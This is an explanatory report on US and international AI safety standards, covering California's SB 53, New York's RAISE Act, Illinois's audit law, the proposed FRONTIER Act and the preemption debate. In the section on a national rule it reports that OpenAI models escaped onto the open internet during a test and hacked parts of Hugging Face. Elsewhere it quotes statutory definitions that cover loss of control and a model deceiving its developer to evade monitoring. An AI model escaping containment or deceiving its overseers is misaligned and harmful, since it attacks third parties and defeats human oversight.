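# National or international AI safety standards: developer lobbying and US government opposition to safety framing

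## What AI safety standards are and who sets them

An AI safety standard is a requirement or test method for limiting the harm an artificial intelligence system can do. Standards can be voluntary or legally binding. Disputes in the United States are mostly over standards for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. US states, the federal government and international bodies could each set standards for these companies, but there is no agreement on which should.

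The politics of the question have moved a long way in a short time. In 2023 OpenAI openly favoured government licences for powerful models, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. By 2026, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, the US federal government was actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier models. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

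"Most capable" is too vague a test for a law, so legislators usually use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25, and its regulators can also designate smaller models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a model can be among the best available and still fall outside the three state laws.

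### Technical standards, legal duties and company frameworks

People use the word "standard" for three different things. One is a technical standard, which describes how to test or manage something in enough detail that different organisations can do it the same way and an outsider can check the result. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, describes the management system an organisation should have for its AI work, including policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An auditor can certify a company against it. Adoption is voluntary, and the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

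A legal duty is something a company must do or face a penalty. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The reporting duty does not include a method for detecting that a model has escaped control, which a technical standard would provide.

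In a safety framework, an AI developer sets its own rules for which dangerous abilities it tests for, what results trigger stronger safeguards, and who decides on a release. The developer also judges its own compliance and can change the rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is one of the earliest. Companies have also made such promises jointly, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and again in Washington in September 2026. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the Washington accord calls for internal monitoring teams, outside assessments, and board committees that receive the audit reports. Its signatories, who included the heads of Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted it as voluntary and "morally binding", so courts cannot enforce it.

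These documents overlap heavily. CSIS compared nine of them, including state bills, the EU's code and the Seoul promises, and found four measures in every one: a written safety framework, publication of at least part of it, an assessment of the model's risks, and steps to reduce them. The documents differ more on which models and harms to cover, and on whether an independent evaluator from outside the company must check the work.

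### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The most direct way to give a standard legal force is to write it into a statute, which California's SB 53 does in both a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but they don't have to meet any particular standard. The strong form applies to incident reports. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. Once it does, meeting the federal document satisfies California law, and failing to meet it violates California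 law. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that the federal government cannot, though only against developers that had chosen to follow it.

SB 53 also turns companies' own promises into legal obligations. According to its preamble, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. The statute therefore requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though each company still chooses most of the content. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that federal law go further by giving agencies the power to start a formal standard-setting process, derive minimum safety measures from the industry's commitments, and require every company to follow them.

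Governments can enforce AI standards through procurement. If a contract requires a standard, a supplier that falls short is in breach. Other customers may benefit too, since a company that has built a safeguard for one large customer has little reason to remove it for the rest. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends security measures for the government's own AI applications. Because the government works with most of the leading developers, CSIS expects sound security practice to become necessary at all of them, which is reasonable but not certain.

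Courts offer a third route, through negligence law. In the United States, a company that injures someone through a lack of reasonable care owes damages, and judges and juries can measure its conduct against a published standard. The injured person can cite a test that the developer skipped, and the developer can cite one that it passed, but neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radio receivers, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. An AI developer that followed weak industry practice could lose on the same reasoning.

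The EU has a more formal mechanism, the harmonised standard. The EU's AI Act states duties in general terms, and the European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to work out the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then prove its case without that presumption, so most have a strong reason to follow the standard. Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, the Act lets their developers rely on a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and the code is more demanding than the Act in places. For example, the code adds a requirement for outside evaluation of frontier models, except where a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified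 evaluators. According to CSIS, industry representatives objected that this went beyond what legislators had agreed.

### The bodies involved

Most of the organisations that write AI standards cannot enforce them.

| Body | What it does | Can it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| US states | Pass and enforce laws on companies that do business in the state | Yes |
| US Congress | Can legislate for the whole country and displace state law | Yes, but it has passed no AI safety statute |
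| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | The Commerce Department's measurement agency; publishes guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework | No |
| CAISI (Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | A small centre within NIST; tests models by agreement with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards | No |
| EU AI Office | The part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market |
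| ISO and IEC | International federations of national standards bodies; publish technical standards for worldwide use | No |
| CEN and CENELEC | Their European counterparts; draft harmonised standards at the Commission's request | Indirectly, through EU law |
| Network of national AI institutes | Government testing bodies, Britain's and America's among them, that compare evaluation methods | No |
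| United Nations | Set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments in 2025 | No |

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers as the basis of the center's work, and developers can legally decline to sign them.

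### Preemption, with a ceiling or a floor

Both the states and Congress can bind developers. When their laws conflict, federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or courts can infer that it meant to. Courts infer this where federal regulation leaves no room for state rules, where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced certain injury claims under state law, even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. A federal AI statute could similarly weaken the route through negligence suits, unless Congress included a savings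 clause, a provision that protects chosen kinds of state law.

Preemption comes in two main forms, and much of the American argument over AI is about which to choose. Floor preemption lets states demand more than the federal rule but not less, while ceiling preemption bars them from demanding more. For example, New York's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and California's within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If Congress set a seven-day deadline, developers in California would have to report within a week under either form, but New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only under a floor.

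Congress has set both floors, which states may exceed, and ceilings, which they may not. The Clean Air Act sets a floor, and states such as California and Connecticut have adopted stricter air-quality standards (Center for Progressive Reform, *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*). For food labels, Congress set a ceiling. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes a 2014 Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal one. Congress has also mixed the two approaches. In 1967 it overrode state rules on vehicle emissions but let California alone apply for a waiver.

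In *Asymmetrical Regulation*, the legal scholar Buzbee (2007) argued that floors and ceilings work quite differently. A floor leaves state regulators and courts free to act when the federal rule proves weak or goes out of date, while a ceiling relies entirely on one institution's decision at one time. Defenders of ceilings see the single decision as the advantage, since manufacturers can plan around one rule. Floors have been much more common than ceilings (Buzbee, 2009).

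The federal government's power to override state AI laws is limited. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court ruling that Congress cannot forbid states to legislate in a field without also creating a federal scheme that regulates private parties. Congress has usually replaced the state laws it preempts with a federal rule, but the proposed moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025 included no replacement. A president also cannot preempt state law merely by announcing a policy. Trump's December 2025 executive order instead set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

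### Safety framing

Governments can justify the same rule in different ways. Safety framing presents AI policy as the prevention of serious harm from AI itself. The main alternatives present it as a matter of national security, innovation, or competition with China. A test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon fits both the safety and security framings, as does much technical work. The framings differ in what else they cover. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons and cyberattacks, and also a model that evades its developer's control. NIST directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and also gives it the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. NIST's examples don't include loss of control, though "such as" leaves room for it.

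### The position in early December 2026

California's was the only one of the three state frontier AI laws in force. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law was due to take effect in part on the same day, but most of its duties, including the country's first compulsory annual audits of frontier developers, would not apply until 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Congress had passed no AI safety statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would set federal rules, was still under revision. The Congress due in January 2027 would have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, too small in either chamber to override a veto by President Trump without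 Republican votes. The European Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August. No global body had power over any developer.

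## The case for a single federal safety standard

The technology industry and members of both parties in Congress have called for one national rule on frontier models. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft the two had released on 4 June. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

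### Why a national rule

Harm from a frontier model would spread beyond the state that regulates its developer. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50", and that protection should not depend on a person's zip code. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes an example from July, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. The victims of such an attack could live anywhere, including in states with no AI law.

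Some opponents of broad preemption accept this point. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wants states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Risks that cross state lines are a good reason to have a federal rule, but a weaker reason to stop states from adding to it, since a strict Californian rule would also protect people in Utah.

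Another argument is that only the federal government has the expertise to judge these models. Assessing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid takes knowledge of weapons and foreign adversaries, some of which is classified. Federal agencies also have access to models before release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily share models with the government for national security and cybersecurity assessment. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have had CAISI work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where appropriate, on security guidelines.

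The FRONTIER Act would use less of this federal expertise than the argument suggests. Private organisations would do the routine assessments, while federal officials would license those organisations, write minimum rules and handle emergencies. Illinois has already passed a law providing for private audits, so that part of the work does not need the federal government.

Industry groups also object to the cost of inconsistent state rules. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said companies need one consistent standard across all 50 states. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. He argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a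 state.

The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the total depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output.

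The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but those cover every kind of AI. Only three states have laws on frontier models, their requirements are similar, and small businesses do not train such models. A single federal rule would save frontier developers some duplicate paperwork, such as filing the same incident report under different deadlines. The larger benefit to them would be protection from laws other states might pass later.

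### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise this threshold but not lower it. This is a weakness because few models exceed the threshold now, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Congress would have to amend the law to cover a dangerous model that fell below the threshold.

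Two higher tiers are defined by a company's revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A company must meet both thresholds to enter a tier, and its affiliates' figures count towards them. Each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

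Three hypothetical companies have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Alder is a research company with wealthy backers and almost nothing to sell. Birch sells AI services and is growing fast. Cedar is a large, established technology company.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $20 million | $3 billion | $40 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $6 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion |
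| Tier | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obey emergency orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for an annual compliance audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
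| Register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retain a licensed IVO | No | No | Yes |

Alder has spent six times the minimum for a large developer, and its model could be as dangerous as Cedar's, yet it needs no framework or auditor until its revenue passes $50 million. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defends the tiers as a way to spare start-ups from red tape. A spending test alone would do that, while the revenue test also exempts a very well-funded company that has not begun to sell anything.

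### What the duties involve

All three companies would have to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how much outsiders took part. The company could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the public version, but it would have to send the Under Secretary the full text.

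Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. The June draft had given developers 15 days to report most incidents.

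Birch and Cedar would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects the weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. SB 53 leaves most of this to each company, but under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, and would have to review those regulations every year. They would be the closest thing in the bill to a federal safety standard in the strict sense, but it is uncertain how demanding they would be. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow".

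The annual audit checks whether a company has followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. For Cedar, the bill adds a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. To license an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.

The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and Cedar simultaneously at least every six months. Cedar then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Cedar must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information undermines an earlier report, the IVO must file a supplement within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

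Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $10,000 a day.

### Emergency orders

Under the bill's strongest power, which was not in the June draft, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover development and internal use as well as public release, and by default it would extend to modified copies of the model.

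Suppose Cedar's IVO concludes on 1 March that one of Cedar's models poses such a risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, by 4 March. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order on 5 March. Cedar would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent.

The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, on 19 April. Cedar has until 15 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If Cedar applies on 15 March, the decision can come as late as 14 April, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. After that, the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same conduct without materially different facts. A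 final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

Until a final order existed, Cedar could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. Ignoring either order would cost it up to $10 million a day, and an executive who wilfully broke one could face ten years in prison.

No state has the staff or national reach to run a process like this, so it is probably the best evidence for the argument from federal capacity. But the Secretary is never required to issue an order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary did not act on an IVO's referral, no one else in the executive branch could restrict the model on those grounds.

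### What states would lose and keep

The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The word "new" could still be disputed in court, since California's duties already exist. The preemption has no expiry date. The June draft would have displaced any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but only for three years.

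States would keep their general laws, such as consumer protection and criminal law, as long as these do not target AI developers. They could still protect children from AI products, regulate businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own AI purchases. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold.

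On incident reporting, the ban on state rules is wider than the federal duties that replace them. The clause covers safety incidents involving any AI model, and the bill defines an AI developer as anyone who builds one. A state apparently could not require incident reports from a company below the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though the bill doesn't require them either. Trahan has since proposed making the federal standard a minimum that states could exceed, a change that Obernolte had not accepted by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues.

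### How clear is the benchmark?

IVOs would judge companies against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In simplified form, a model passes if

expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens.

The obvious objection is that this definition is too vague to serve as a standard. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. An IVO that puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 10% would calculate a loss of $100 billion and fail it. Competent assessors could easily disagree by this much, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from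 which to determine the probability. The benefits are also hard to measure, because the definition doesn't specify whether a developer's profits count, or how to weigh a gain to customers against deaths among people who never used the model.

A second problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Under the 1% estimate, a $100 million safeguard that halved the probability would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it is clearly worth buying. But the model already passes under the bill's definition without it, and a more profitable model could carry more risk and still pass. Negligence law handles this better. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, and under that test the developer should buy the safeguard.

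The bill offers a partial answer by letting the Under Secretary and the IVOs fill in the detail. Each applicant for a licence must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments and can consult expert panels on particular risks. An IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This approach is reasonable because the technology changes faster than statutes do, and precise tests written into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028.

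Two IVOs with different approved methods could reach different verdicts on the same model, and a developer could choose the more lenient IVO, which weakens the claim to a single standard. The threat of losing a licence gives IVOs a reason to be strict, but the bill removes another by making them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

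The bill also imposes no direct penalty for falling short of the benchmark. Cedar must respond to its IVO's recommendations or face a fine, but the bill contains no general duty to carry them out. The Under Secretary's regulations could create one, since they must set out when corrective action is mandatory. How much the bill would require of developers therefore depends heavily on an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. Many safety groups want Congress to settle more of this itself. A September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for a law under which the government, not AI companies, sets binding safety standards.

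### Links to international standards

A company's framework must explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" for reducing risk. Trahan's summary treats this as a requirement to incorporate them. A developer would have a lot of choice, because the bill names no particular document and does not define "widely-accepted". A company could adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, draw on the EU's Code of Practice, or rely mostly on American industry guidance. The Under Secretary's regulations on frameworks must address this item, so they could make a specific international standard compulsory for large developers, though the bill does not require this.

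The June draft covered international standards in much more detail. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes coalitions with like-minded governments, led by the Energy Department and NIST, that would promote standards written mainly by the private sector. American officials would also have argued abroad for standards developed in the United States and worked to counter the influence of foreign adversaries. China could not have joined a coalition unless the US Trade Representative certified China's compliance with World Trade Organization rules. The sponsors saw national and international standards as complementary, and saw a strong American system as the basis for shaping other countries' standards.

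The draft would also have established CAISI in law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and the power to pay technical experts more than ordinary federal salaries. CAISI would have licensed the IVOs and worked with its counterparts abroad on compatible testing methods. A statutory basis matters because the next administration can easily rename or close a centre that was set up by executive authority alone.

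The FRONTIER Act keeps neither part. It does not mention CAISI, and it gives the licensing role to the new Under Secretary. Congress could still pass the missing parts separately, since the June draft took its CAISI provisions from an existing Senate bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. On its own, the FRONTIER Act would create a national regulator without instructing it to coordinate with other countries.

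### Other federal proposals

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had put forward a broader draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026. It covers chatbots, copyright and children's use of social media as well as frontier safety. The draft includes a compulsory federal evaluation programme for advanced AI, a statutory basis for CAISI, international standards coalitions and a preemption clause.

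In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, negotiated through the summer with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their approach relied more on government staff. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test its products. The negotiators also discussed giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model's release, and preempting state laws on certain risks. This proposal was also vague, because they had not publicly settled what "reasonable" would mean.

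The talks stalled. Cruz had already postponed a committee vote from July to September, and in late September he told Everett and Gold that the bill still had no bipartisan agreement (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). After the election, he said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

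Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the same committee, published her own framework in October. It would have NIST write safety standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she also wants common safety standards with American allies and an emergency channel to China, modelled on the Cold War link with Moscow. Of the federal proposals, hers most clearly assigns the writing of the safety standard to a government standards body. But it is an outline and leaves open much of what the FRONTIER Act spells out.

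Cantwell could chair the committee from January. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state law.

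## The case for letting states set stricter rules

Many supporters of state rules would rather Congress acted first. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, thinks AI regulation should be a federal priority but wants states to adopt their own safeguards, according to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026). Doug Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, yet he sponsored the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill on frontier AI. It would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Fiefia withdrew the bill earlier in the year and, Keith reports, plans to reintroduce it next session.

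Congress has been slow to pass AI legislation, which gives states a reason not to wait. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved 11 bills in July carrying most of the Great American AI Act, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". At the panel Keith covered on 1 December, none of the three speakers predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Voters seem to want more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

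Delay in Congress justifies state laws only until Congress passes a law of its own. Supporters of letting states go further after that need other arguments, mainly that states find out what works and that a federal limit on how strict state rules can be would go out of date.

### What the three state laws require

All three state laws use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but California and New York apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the compute threshold, all from OpenAI and xAI.

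| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Partly from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Report an imminent threat to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
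| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside assessors. The audit under Illinois's SB 315 checks that a company is following its own safety framework and making the required disclosures. The bill also places duties on the auditors, who can face penalties themselves. It passed with support from both parties, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

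The penalties are small for a company with $500 million in revenue. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of that company's annual revenue. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would be much tougher because it counts each day of a violation separately.

### What the state experiments have shown

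Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. The frontier sections of the federal Great American AI Act already borrow heavily from the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to DLA Piper.

Outside audits are a good example. New York legislators put an audit requirement in the first version of the RAISE Act but removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and dropped it before the final vote. Illinois then kept its requirement, which at least showed that one could get through a legislature, and the FRONTIER Act now includes an annual audit for large developers.

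CSIS compared six state bills and found that modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does, became law while stronger ones failed. The strongest was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have put duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers, and would have required a way to shut a model down completely. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan have no shutdown provision. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but legislators removed that ban.

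CSIS takes this as a sign that states are useful test beds and that their laws could serve as a blueprint for Congress. The finding weakens the fear that states will regulate recklessly, but it also weakens the case for relying on them, because it suggests that a state bill passes when the companies find it acceptable. Common industry practice is a weak standard. CSIS cites a review by SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%.

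The pattern may be changing. CSIS, whose analysis ended in June 2026, counted the Massachusetts bill among the lightest. In July the Massachusetts Senate added mandatory outside evaluations to the bill. If it became law, the state's rules would be the strictest in the country.

So far, these experiments have shown more about which rules can pass than about which rules prevent harm. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the other two laws have not yet taken effect. Even with more time, their effect on safety would be hard to measure, because people in Texas and California use the same models. If a developer improves its safeguards to comply with California law, Texans get them too, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. States can more easily test whether a rule is workable. They can learn whether incident reports filed within 72 hours contain anything useful, whether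 there are enough qualified auditors, and how much companies redact.

### How quickly a ceiling could go out of date

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" when the June draft came out. He told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, that it would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms. He also described state lawmakers as a "backstop for tech accountability" during two decades in which Congress stalled. Fiefia said of the draft's three-year preemption, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt state law with no expiry date, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

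New York's experience shows how quickly a legal definition can become outdated. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that reportedly cost only $6 million. Legislators then added a category to the RAISE Act for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. They later removed it, probably because developers could find other ways to make small models powerful.

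The best evidence for letting states set stricter rules may be the FRONTIER Act. Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and by November, according to Lau and colleagues, she was rewriting it so that companies would also have to disclose recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to develop new AI largely without people) and submit it to audits. Had the July text already been law, states could not have imposed those duties themselves and would have had to wait for Congress to amend it.

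Under a federal ceiling, the new Under Secretary would still have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them. States can be slow too, as Fiefia's year-long wait to reintroduce his bill shows. But if the Under Secretary chose to do nothing, any state could still set stricter rules under a federal floor, while none could under a ceiling.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the July bill would give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included whistleblower protections. California's and Illinois's protections would probably survive the July bill, since whistleblowing is not one of the three subjects it bars states from regulating.

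### From the 99–1 vote to a federal floor

On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems but exempted criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

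Opponents of preemption can fairly cite that vote as proof that senators of both parties disliked a blanket ban. The vote is weaker evidence of how senators would view the FRONTIER Act, which covers only a few subjects and replaces state duties with federal ones.

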